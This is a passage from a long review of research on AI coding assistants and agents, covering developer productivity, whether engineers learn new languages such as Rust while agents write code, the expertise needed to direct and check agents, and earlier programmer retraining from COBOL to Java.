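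The closest experiments don't have this design. In a randomized trial using a Python library new to the participants, those with an AI assistant weren't clearly faster. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten developers with an average of six and a half years' experience spent up to two hours and 15 minutes adding features to a web application they had never seen. They had to pass hidden tests on each feature before moving to the next. But all ten used Copilot, so the study can't show whether it made them faster, and all had at least three years' experience with the application's main technologies.

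*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) did compare work with and without an agent, but the technology was familiar to the engineers and probably much less familiar to the AI. The four engineers, at a German company, program industrial robots in RAPID, the robot manufacturer's own language. On two days eight weeks apart, they worked on tasks such as finding errors and reversing a robot's path, using the agent for half of each day. Those who used it in the morning on the first day used it in the afternoon on the second.

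The agent made the engineers faster only at writing large numbers of nearly identical movement routines. They gave it even trivial changes that they could have made more quickly themselves, and it had no access to the simulation in which they normally check a robot's movements. Its results improved on the second day, especially in following the company's programming standards. By then the engineers had had more practice, and Fares and Herbold had given the agent the language manual and rules for writing RAPID, so either change could explain the improvement.

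The company couldn't use cloud services because of customer confidentiality, so it ran the agent on an open-weight model small enough for its single graphics processor. The results with esoteric languages suggest that a stronger model might have done better. Even so, an employer that introduces a new language and an agent together should expect its engineers to be slow with both at first.

Engineers seem to use agents for unfamiliar work. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a company case study, many described using them in code or technologies they didn't know, or on tasks they would otherwise have put off. Only one of 44 answers was that the work would have happened anyway, just more slowly. The median respondent reported saving nine hours in the past week. That figure probably includes work nobody would have done by hand, and it leaves out the time colleagues spent dealing with AI-generated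 material.

### The cost to reviewers and maintainers

Faster work by one engineer can slow down the people who review or later change her code. The second phase of *Echoes of AI* tested the effect on later changes in a randomized trial. Another 75 developers, working without AI, extended randomly assigned solutions from the first phase, some written with AI and some without. The median time was 136 minutes for the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the rest, but the times varied so widely that the difference could easily be due to chance. Code quality was about the same.

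Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in this phase but had 75, enough to reliably detect only large effects. The result is reassuring about small additions to a small program, but it provides little evidence about the payment system, where the next engineer might have to work out why the code treats one bank's refunds differently.

In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) found signs that Copilot increased the burden on reviewers in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. GitHub initially recommended Copilot for only some programming languages, so they compared projects in those languages with projects in others, before and after Copilot's preview in June 2021. In the recommended languages, core developers reviewed 6.5% more code but made 19% fewer commits, while some of the least active contributors made 43.5%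 more commits. Submitted code also needed 2.4% more rework before projects accepted it.

The extra reviewing can explain the whole fall in core developers' commits only if they spent about three times as much time reviewing as writing code. If they spent equal time on both, most of the fall must have another cause, such as a move to other projects. Xu and colleagues inferred the use of Copilot from a project's main language and couldn't see who had used it. The version they studied was an early completion tool, not an agent. A core developer who writes less and reviews more isn't necessarily less productive, despite the paper's title.

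Agents have made review a bigger constraint in companies too. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. As a result, the firms' software output rose less than their coding did. The delays could be longer in a company moving to Rust, where only a few engineers can review the code.

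In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. After autonomous agents arrived, the cumulative increase in commits reached 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to steps that people still have to do. App marketplaces gained new apps, but total app use didn't rise.

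An employer could therefore hear that AI has nearly tripled its engineers' output or raised it by less than a third, depending on the measure used. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of AI coding assistants. A typical study used about five.

### Whether juniors still gain most

Several trials of completion and chat tools found that less experienced developers gained most. Cui and colleagues ran the largest, giving Copilot to randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. As Borg and colleagues recount, those with Copilot completed 26% more tasks, and juniors gained more than seniors. But in a trial with 96 Google developers, it was the senior participants who were faster with AI.

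A senior engineer who moves to Rust has general experience but doesn't know the language. She can expect to gain as much from AI as a beginner if it makes up for not knowing the language, but not if it mainly makes up for a lack of general experience. A trial at ANZ Bank suggests that AI helps with unfamiliar languages, because the developers who were less proficient in Python benefited most from Copilot. Xu and colleagues found a large increase in commits among less active contributors, which is also consistent with this, since those contributors may have been experienced engineers who didn't know the project well.

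It's unclear whether the pattern holds for agents. None of the trials that Quispe and Xu reviewed tested agents separately from other tools. Ye and Daniotti et al. found larger gains among senior developers, but their data mostly predate agents. METR's second trial covered agents, but its developers had a median of ten years' experience, so it can't show how juniors would have done.

Experience with AI may matter more than either kind of seniority. In METR's survey, people who had used AI tools for longer reported larger gains, although those who gain most may also be more likely to keep using them. Fares and Herbold likewise found that experience with AI mattered more than experience in robotics for an engineer's success with the agent. Their study included only four engineers, but a company could check whether the same is true of its own staff before deciding whom to move to the new language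 first.

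## Whether engineers learn a new technology when AI helps with the code

Researchers test whether people learn a technology while AI helps them with the code by taking the AI away and seeing what they can do alone. Several such experiments appeared in 2026, mostly with students and on tasks lasting an hour or two. People who had used AI usually knew less about the work they had just done than people who had worked without it, although those who asked the AI for explanations often did about as well.

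### A trial with a new Python library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomized trial with 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program starts one job, such as fetching a record, and works on others while it waits. Learning Trio is a smaller step than learning a new language, but it involves new concepts as well as new function names.

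Participants had at most 35 minutes to write both a timer that prints every second while other functions run and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant, which had access to their code and would write the whole solution if asked. All participants then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, what pieces of code do, and where the errors in them are.

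The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Dividing that gap by the typical spread of scores within a group gives a Cohen's d of 0.738. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77% of the people without AI. A gap this large would be unlikely if AI made no difference (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17% of the quiz, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% and 67%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. By either figure, the AI group earned about a quarter fewer points than the group without AI.

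In return, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the AI. The time limit may have hidden part of the saving, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI did save time, and the learning loss was more than twice as large as in the main trial (d = 1.7). Several people without AI struggled with ordinary Python syntax, such as formatting text. Only 60% of the group without AI finished both tasks, compared with 90% of the AI group. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main trial because they wanted to study Trio, not Python. An engineer starting in Rust would struggle with syntax too, so the pilot may be closer to her situation, but 20 people are too few for a reliable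 estimate.

### Experienced programmers learned less too

The table in Shen and Tamkin's paper shows that 29 of the 52 participants had at least seven years of coding experience, and only four had three years or less. The participants were new to Trio, much as the payments engineer is new to Rust. Anthropic's summary describes them as mostly junior, which makes the result sound like a warning about beginning programmers.

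The AI group scored lower on average in every experience band, but each band had too few participants to show whether the gap was smaller for experienced people. Participants reported their own years of experience, which may include study or hobby projects, although most worked as professional or freelance developers.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the participants and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

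| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
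| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Weighted by group size, the average for the 12 people in the first three rows was about 69%, roughly the same as for the group without AI. The average for the 12 in the last three rows was about 33%, so this half of the AI users accounted for the whole drop in the average.

The two people at the top of the table worked almost like the four who had the assistant write everything, but they then asked questions about the code. They took four and a half minutes longer than those four and scored more than twice as high. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

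Each group had only two to seven people, so one unusual participant could change its average a lot. People also chose their own way of working. Someone who already knew more about asynchronous programming may have found it easier to ask good questions, and would have done better on the quiz anyway. The habits in the table seem worth trying, but these results can't show that an engineer who adopted them would learn more.

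### Learning from errors

According to Shen and Tamkin, people probably learned Trio partly by making mistakes with it. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, and the median AI user into one. Many errors were just mistyped names, but some came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, a programmer who wants the program to wait for one second has to write the first of these lines:

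```python
await trio.sleep(1)   # waits for one second
trio.sleep(1)         # doesn't wait
```

The second line prepares the call but never runs it, and Python warns that the call "was never awaited". To remove the warning, a participant had to work out what `await` does, which was a topic on the quiz. The gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code, as one would expect if the gap came from practice with errors.

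This is still a hypothesis, because the trial didn't vary the number of errors independently of AI use. It fits the seven people who asked only about concepts well, since they made many errors and fixed them on their own. It also fits the four who left debugging to the assistant and scored lowest. But the two highest scorers learned by asking about code the assistant had written for them, so making errors can't be the only way to learn.

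An agent would spare the payments engineer most of these errors. When she writes Rust code that uses a vector she has already moved, the compiler error could teach her about ownership. If an agent wrote the code, it would fix the error itself, and she might never know there had been one.

### Whether agents make the loss larger

Shen and Tamkin tested a chat tool and a model from 2024, and they expect people to learn even less with agents. Chat users had to work out what to ask, and some reread the instructions as they did. An agent's user can skip much of this, so she is more likely to end up like the four people who had the assistant write everything.

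Engineers may not need to learn what an agent can supply. A student in a later experiment asked what the point of learning it all was "when the AI can build it out for you". Shen and Tamkin can't answer this, because they didn't measure whether people with low scores did worse work afterwards. Forgetting how to use `await` does little harm if the agent never leaves it out. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, accepts that losing routine skills looks harmless as long as AI is always available and reliable, but argues that it isn't harmless on tasks where the AI makes mistakes and somebody has to catch them. An engineer would need debugging skills for that, and those suffered most in the Trio trial.

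The student took part in the closest test so far of learning with an agent. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) asked 54 computer science students, with an average of about five years' coding experience, to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half of them, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about their code, then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help.

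The agent users built the game faster and more accurately but understood their code much less well (d above 0.8). They added the new features slightly more successfully, but only because they started from better code. After adjusting for the quality of the first version, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent users did worse.

Students who knew more about web programming at the start understood their code better, whether they used the chatbot or the agent. They also built better games with the chatbot, but nearly everyone who used the agent built a good one. It would therefore have been hard to tell from the games alone which agent users understood their code, and a manager could have the same problem with a team's first features in Rust.

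Agent users who accepted changes one file at a time got 78% of the questions right, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes automatically. The first group also knew more beforehand, yet still scored below the average chatbot user, so reviewing an agent's code may teach less than writing it. However, the students were working in familiar web languages, and the experiment measured whether they understood one program, not whether they had learned a new technology.

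Experienced developers can keep track of what an agent builds. In *Beyond the Prompt*, the ten developers who used Copilot then had to explain their solutions. Eight of them understood their solutions to a degree that matched their performance. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and one passed few but explained it well. The study had no group that worked by hand, so it can't show whether the agent reduced anyone's understanding.

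### Tests after two days and after three months

To measure what engineers retain, a study has to test them again some time after the task. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested 55 computer science students immediately after three short exercises in C and again 48 hours later. Those who used ChatGPT wrote better code than those who used web search, but they remembered less.

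| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score for the code | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

The ChatGPT users didn't forget noticeably faster, so they had probably learned less to begin with. Some questions were about details of the code participants had submitted, which people are more likely to remember if they wrote the code themselves. The gap therefore overstates the difference in what they knew about C. In an earlier experiment with Python beginners that Bergh and Vassar cite, AI made no significant difference to what the beginners remembered, either immediately or a week later.

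People may also try less hard after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants used GPT-5 for about ten minutes and then lost access without warning. The first two experiments used fraction problems and the third used reading questions.

| | Solved without AI, after using it | Solved by people who never had it |
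| --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% |

The AI users also skipped more questions, though in the second experiment that difference could have been chance. The lower scores in that experiment came mostly from the 61% who said they had used AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. As in the Trio trial, participants chose how to use AI.

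Participants in the experiments by Liu and colleagues took the test right after losing access to the AI, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. Some may simply have been annoyed at losing it. An engineer whose team is waiting for a Rust fix has more reason to keep trying.

The longest trial was encouraging for experienced people. Yao recounts that practising patent lawyers worked with or without AI for three months and then did a task without it. The senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the seniors who hadn't, by 0.45 standard deviations according to The Signal, a newsletter, which also reports that the trial covered 133 lawyers at 11 US firms. The juniors who had used AI showed no average gain, but more of them did very well or very badly.

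The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), describes a tool that both drafts and critiques patent claims. Senior lawyers may have learned from the criticism because they knew enough to judge it. The payments engineer is senior in software but new to Rust, so it isn't clear which group of lawyers she would resemble. Yao also describes a call centre where workers handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than before they had it, so they seem to have learned something from using it.

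Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests and practice, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed these signs more strongly improved slightly less. Users one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no clear loss. In one of those contests, recent entrants whose practice had shifted furthest towards these signs tended to score higher.

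Yao's explanation is that some people practise with AI and others have AI do the practice for them, and the record of solved problems looks the same in both cases. But good programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt, so the measure may partly reflect ability.

AI may be more useful for learning where there are few other ways to learn. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates ChatGPT's effect on GitHub developers by looking at what happened when some of them lost access to it. The paper concludes that ChatGPT helped them learn complex, specialised or fast-changing languages, but made little difference where good documentation and active online communities were already available. GitHub activity is weak evidence of learning, but the result makes sense for an engineer who has no expert colleague to ask.

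### Losing skills engineers already have

The most discussed evidence that people lose existing skills when they rely on AI comes from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the evidence that doctors came to depend on AI for detection as contested. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. An earlier randomized trial also found that this kind of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it harder to argue that doctors came to depend on it. For software, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds only usage data and developers' own reports. *Agents That Teach* (2026) warns that programming skills deteriorate without practice, but part of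 its evidence is the Trio trial, which tested whether people learned something new, not whether they lost existing skills.

Aviation may be a better guide to which skills are at risk. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but has weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If programming is similar, the payments engineer might still be able to write Python after a year of delegating to AI but take longer to work out why the refund service had stopped.

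Experienced programmers report changes of this kind. In the survey by Mali and colleagues, programmers rated statements from 1 to 5, once for working with AI and once for working without it. With AI, they gave higher ratings for losing track of what their code was supposed to do (3.7 compared with 2.9) and lower ratings for having control over its design (3.4 compared with 4.5). Averaged over all 26 statements, ratings were clearly lower with AI only among people with at least five years of experience.

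The same programmers agreed less with "I learn new programming languages" when they worked with AI than when they worked without it (3.1 compared with 3.7). This doesn't contradict Quispe and Xu, who counted the languages programmers published code in, not the languages they learned. But for many experienced programmers, most of the work they did without AI came early in their careers, when they had more languages left to learn, so some of the difference may come from career stage rather than AI.

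### Training that keeps the learning

An employer that wants its engineers to know Rust can still let them use AI. In a high-school maths experiment that Yao describes, access to ordinary ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades.

The same idea has worked with programmers, at least over a week. In *HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026), 40 college students worked on three programming tasks in Vue.js, a JavaScript framework for building web pages. All could use a chatbot and had some training in how to ask it for help. For half of them, an add-on called HelpCoach also checked each question before it reached the chatbot. If the question was vague, HelpCoach prompted the student to say what they didn't know and what kind of help would be useful, such as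 a hint or a worked example. A week later, this group remembered considerably more than the other half (d = 1.1). Because everyone used AI, the experiment can't show whether students with HelpCoach learned as much as they would have without a chatbot.

This kind of support may also make people better at maintaining their code. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which people with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people whose AI use included learning support. When both groups later had to maintain software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the group with learning support.

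Anthropic points to the Learning and Explanatory modes in Claude Code and to ChatGPT's Study Mode as existing settings for learners, but none of these experiments tested them. An engineer can also do much of this without special software. After the agent fixes an ownership error, she could ask what caused it, then predict what a slightly different version would do and run it to check. In the Trio trial, people who asked about finished code took about a quarter longer than those who didn't. If the delay is similar here, an employer might accept it for her first few weeks in Rust, then have her stop the exercises once she could read the language well.

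An employer that wants to know whether an engineer is learning a new technology while using AI should wait a few weeks before testing her without it. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a study of an introductory programming course, students took their last test on paper about six weeks after they were taught how to use AI for learning. Someone would also need to supervise the test, because in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

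## How much an engineer must know to direct and check an agent

An engineer who learns little Rust while an agent writes it could still deliver good Rust programs if she can tell the agent what to do and notice when the result is wrong. If she can learn to do this in a few weeks, retraining will be cheap. But if it takes years of experience in Rust, agents will save her employer much less than you would expect from the amount of code they produce.

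The largest dataset on this comes from Anthropic, which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model read the transcripts instead of researchers and answered set questions, such as who made each decision, how expert the user seemed and whether the session succeeded.

### Who decides what

In an average session, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, which approach to take and what counts as finished. They made about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Anthropic counts the choice of programming language as execution, so some users may have left that choice to the agent too.

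Claude did more per instruction for people who knew more about the task. An instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions, such as reading a file or running a command, while one from an expert led to about 12. Much of this difference comes from the kinds of work experts do. Among otherwise similar sessions, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with only 9% more actions, or about 41% more from bottom to top.

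### Success at each level of expertise

The expertise rating reflects how well the user knew the task, not their seniority. The model based the rating on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. A session counted as a verified success if the user had apparently achieved the goal and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's confirmation.

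| Outcome | Novices | Higher levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

"Trouble" means errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. An abandoned session is one that failed without producing any code. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and allowed for whether the user worked in software, so the gaps don't arise only because experts choose different tasks.

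Moving from novice to intermediate raises verified success by at least 13 percentage points, while the levels from intermediate to expert differ by no more than five points. This suggests that an employer would get most of the benefit by giving its engineers a working grasp of a new technology and would gain little more by paying for mastery.

Being a programmer mattered less than expertise in the task. In sessions that produced code, software workers had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupations came within seven percentage points of software workers. Managers did slightly better than software workers, but perhaps only because they are more likely to tell Claude when they got what they wanted, which counts as hard evidence of success.

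### Problems with the ratings

The same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and the criteria overlap. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, the session is more likely to count as a verified success. A session that goes well for other reasons may also make its user look competent, because Claude has little to correct. The rating method could therefore account for some of the gap between 15% and 28%. The figures for abandoned sessions are a little more reliable, since they depend partly on whether the session produced any code.

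Anthropic sells the tool and benefits if people in every occupation believe they can use it. The company could not see what happened to the code after the sessions, so a refund program that passed its tests but later paid the wrong customers would count as a success. Because the analysis compares sessions by different people, it doesn't show that a novice who took a course would do as well as the people now rated intermediate.

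For retraining, the biggest problem is that the rating mixes knowledge of the problem with knowledge of the language. The payments engineer would look like an expert when she described a refund rule and like a novice when she asked why the compiler had rejected her vector. The "working grasp" that brings most of the gain could be of refunds, which she has understood for years, or of Rust, which she would have to learn.

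Data from outside the company suggest that a session can go well and still leave faults in the code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. An AI model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, yet only 59% of agent-written code ended up in commits.

Baumann and colleagues also ran an automated scan for security flaws. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code people wrote alone and 0.15 for code they wrote with an agent. People may leave different kinds of projects to agents, and scanners raise false alarms, so the use of agents may not explain the whole difference.

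### Knowledge of the problem and knowledge of the language

Anthropic concludes that directing Claude well depends more on knowing the domain than on being able to write code. If that is right, the payments engineer already has most of what she needs. Two experiments separate her kinds of knowledge more clearly than the session ratings do, and both suggest that general programming knowledge also matters.

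*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) asked 100 students to recreate or extend small web applications, such as a meal planner, by instructing an agent without ever seeing the code. The students also wrote an essay and took a programming test in pseudocode, which isn't tied to any real programming language. Programming test scores were a better predictor of how well the students' applications worked (r = 0.39) than essay scores were (r = 0.29).

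The students can't have benefited from reading the code, so general programming knowledge seems to help people direct an agent even when they don't use the language. An engineer with ten years of Python has plenty of that knowledge. But a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in results. The graders also judged only how the applications behaved, so hidden faults didn't affect the scores.

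The second experiment tested whether people could find errors by reading. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short piece of Java by themselves and another with a chat tool. The researchers then planted errors in both, and in a third piece that the participants had never seen.

| Code | Errors found | Estimated seconds per error |
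| --- | --- | --- |
| Written without AI | 88.5% | 32.5 |
| Written with the chat tool | 80% | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 |

In an experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants who rated their general programming skill one point higher on a five-point scale needed about 37% less time per error. Their skill in Java made no clear difference. But all of them knew at least basic Java, and the researchers had chosen errors that didn't test knowledge of the language, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. The result may therefore not apply to someone who knows programming but not Rust.

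An agent's code may also be harder to check than the chat tool's, because an engineer who delegates a whole feature may not see the code until it is finished. That code could then be more like the code participants had never seen, in which they missed a third of the errors.

### A refund total that turns negative

Some errors depend on a rule of the language. Suppose an agent writes this Rust function to add up a day's refunds in cents:

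```rust
fn total_refunds(cents: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    cents.iter().sum()
}
```

To a Python programmer this looks fine. Whole numbers in Python can grow as large as necessary, but a Rust programmer has to choose a size, and an `i32` can't go above 2,147,483,647. In cents, that is about $21.5 million. If a product recall pushes one day's refunds to $25 million, the total no longer fits. With Rust's default settings, the version built for actual use wraps around to the negative end of the range instead of stopping, and reports refunds of about minus $17.9 million.

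A test with a dozen ordinary refunds would pass. So would a comparison with the old Python program on last month's data, unless a day's total was large enough to overflow. Rust normally runs tests in a mode that stops the program when a number overflows, but that helps only if a test includes a large enough total.

Someone who knows Rust would notice `i32` next to an amount of money and ask how large the total can get. The payments engineer could answer at once, because she remembers the last recall, but nothing in her Python experience would lead her to ask. Finding the error takes both kinds of knowledge, though they can come from two people. Using `i64` fixes the error because it has room for any realistic total. A good agent might choose `i64` unprompted, so this is an example of what she could miss, not a prediction of what the agent will write.

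If one engineer on the team knows about overflow, the others don't have to. That engineer can change one Rust setting so that the finished program stops instead of reporting a wrong total. The employer then pays for that knowledge once, which costs much less than training every engineer to spot the problem.

General experience also helps engineers find other faults that tests miss. One flaw Baumann and colleagues found in the commits was SQL injection, in which a program puts a user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker can add their own commands. Tests that use ordinary names as input still pass. An experienced Python engineer probably knows the danger, but she still has to recognise it in Rust. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, a 2026 comparison of human and AI code, also warns that pass rates don't capture differences in reliability, maintainability and security,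 and its recommendations include safety practices specific to each language.

### When checking becomes the limit

Even an engineer who could find every error might not have time to look. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, the human capacity to check it will limit how much of it is worth having. They write the cost of checking a task as

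$$c_H = w \cdot \frac{t}{S}$$

where $w$ is the checker's pay, $t$ is how long an error takes to show itself, and $S$ is the checker's experience. A compiler error appears within seconds, but a wrong refund total might stay hidden until the end of the month, and somebody is responsible for the damage until then. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

Suppose a Rust expert has three times the payments engineer's relevant experience and earns one and a half times as much. By this formula, the expert's checks cost half as much as hers. But if demand for Rust reviewers raised the expert's pay to four times hers, the same checks would cost a third more than hers.

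In Quispe and Xu's model, an engineer stops delegating when checking takes too much effort. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to delegate without checking, because the companies gain from the cheap work immediately and other people bear part of the damage.

In their model, a check that a computer can perform, such as a unit test, counts as execution and becomes cheap along with the rest. People still have to check the cases nobody thought to test, like the recall. The paper also warns against relying on AI to check AI, since two models trained on similar data may overlook the same things and give false confidence. It argues this but doesn't measure it. A second agent could easily notice the `i32`, and compilers and security scanners work differently from AI models, so they don't necessarily miss the same things.

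Catalini and colleagues also predict a shortage of people who can check AI's work. People gain experience by doing routine work, and if AI does that work, fewer beginners will become experts. They call this the "missing junior loop". They are concerned mainly with people at the start of their careers, but the payments engineer is also a beginner in Rust. If agents write all of the company's Rust, its few Rust experts may have no successors. Catalini and colleagues suggest replacing the lost experience with deliberate practice, which for an employer would mean paying for training again.

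The formula has a single figure for experience, so it doesn't separate knowledge of Rust from knowledge of refunds. It does show another way that knowing the business helps. The payments engineer could have each day's refund total compared with the bank's records, so that a negative total would be caught the next morning instead of at the end of the month. That would make checking easier without her having to learn any Rust. The comparison wouldn't reveal an SQL injection flaw, though, because the totals would be correct until someone exploited it.

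Developers already report difficulty checking the code that agents generate. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use agents, conducted in August and September 2026. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep pace with the code agents generate, and 51% reported difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. About 54% used agents to explore unfamiliar code bases or technologies, where such problems are presumably hardest to see.

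Engineers also need to check an agent's actions, since a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An engineer who doesn't know Rust's tools may have little basis for refusing an agent's request to install a package or run an unfamiliar command.

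### Who checks the code

Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't ensure that people look for them. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting AI and judge it mainly by running it. Respondents were evenly split among professional developers, novices and people with no programming background. All three groups had similar opinions of the code, which they considered useful for prototypes but often flawed.

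The groups differed more in what they did about the flaws. About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and the only people who never do were non-developers. When something went wrong, non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again instead of debugging, and more likely to give up because they couldn't understand the code.

Once Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how long people had used these tools and how many hours a week they spent using them and coding without them, being a professional no longer made a clear difference. People who did more coding without AI checked more often and were less likely to ask the AI to try again. An engineer who delegates everything might therefore get out of the habit of checking, besides losing practice in debugging, the skill that suffered most in the Trio trial. But people who like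 to understand their code may simply code more by hand and check more.

The survey also relied on people's own accounts, and some were unsure of their experience level. Of the 96 participants whose answers the researchers could compare, 25 had put themselves in a different experience group four weeks earlier. The question about coding without AI covered all languages together, so the results can't show whether writing Python by hand would help the payments engineer check Rust.

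An engineer may check an agent's code least carefully when she is new to a language, which is when she most needs to check it. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) reports that developers accepted AI suggestions more readily when a task felt either very familiar or very unfamiliar. In her first weeks of using Rust, she might accept code that she would question a few months later.

An employer could find out how much Rust its engineers need by adapting Oertel's experiment. It could plant errors in Rust code from its own payment system, some that break a refund rule and some that depend on how Rust works, and see which ones engineers find after two weeks and again after three months. If they found the refund errors at two weeks but still missed the Rust errors at three months, the employer would need more training or a few Rust experts to review the work.

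## What happened to programmers in earlier changes of technology

Employers were retraining experienced programmers long before AI could write code. Their experience shows roughly how long it takes to change languages without AI agents, and what happens to programmers when demand for their language disappears. The evidence from the 1990s is mostly remarks by a few managers, but economists have followed individual workers for years in the case of Adobe Flash, a tool for making web games and animations.

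### From COBOL to Java

In the early 1990s, banks and insurers kept their accounts on mainframes (large central computers) and wrote the programs in COBOL, a business language from the early 1960s. Over the next decade, many wanted new systems for PC networks and then for the internet, and chose object-oriented languages such as Smalltalk, C++ and Java. They had to decide whether their COBOL programmers could learn these languages.

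Banks expected the move from mainframes and minicomputers to PC networks to be gradual. American Banker's *Deployment of new software tools leaves programmers out in the cold* reports a 1994 survey of the 150 largest US banks. Just under 30,000 people at financial institutions were developing programs for mainframes and minicomputers. The survey predicted that this number would fall by nearly 5,000, about a sixth, by 1997, and that the number programming PC networks would rise by about as much.

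Home Depot, a US chain of home improvement stores, moved what IT World Canada's *In comes Java* calls "a small army" of programmers from COBOL and similar languages to Java. Kathy Tadlock, a manager there, said they took four months on average to become productive and about nine to become truly proficient. The article doesn't give the number of programmers, explain how Home Depot judged either stage, or mention anyone who gave up. If the averages cover only those who succeeded, they leave out the time spent retraining those who didn't. Tadlock also said these programmers often knew well what large business systems require.

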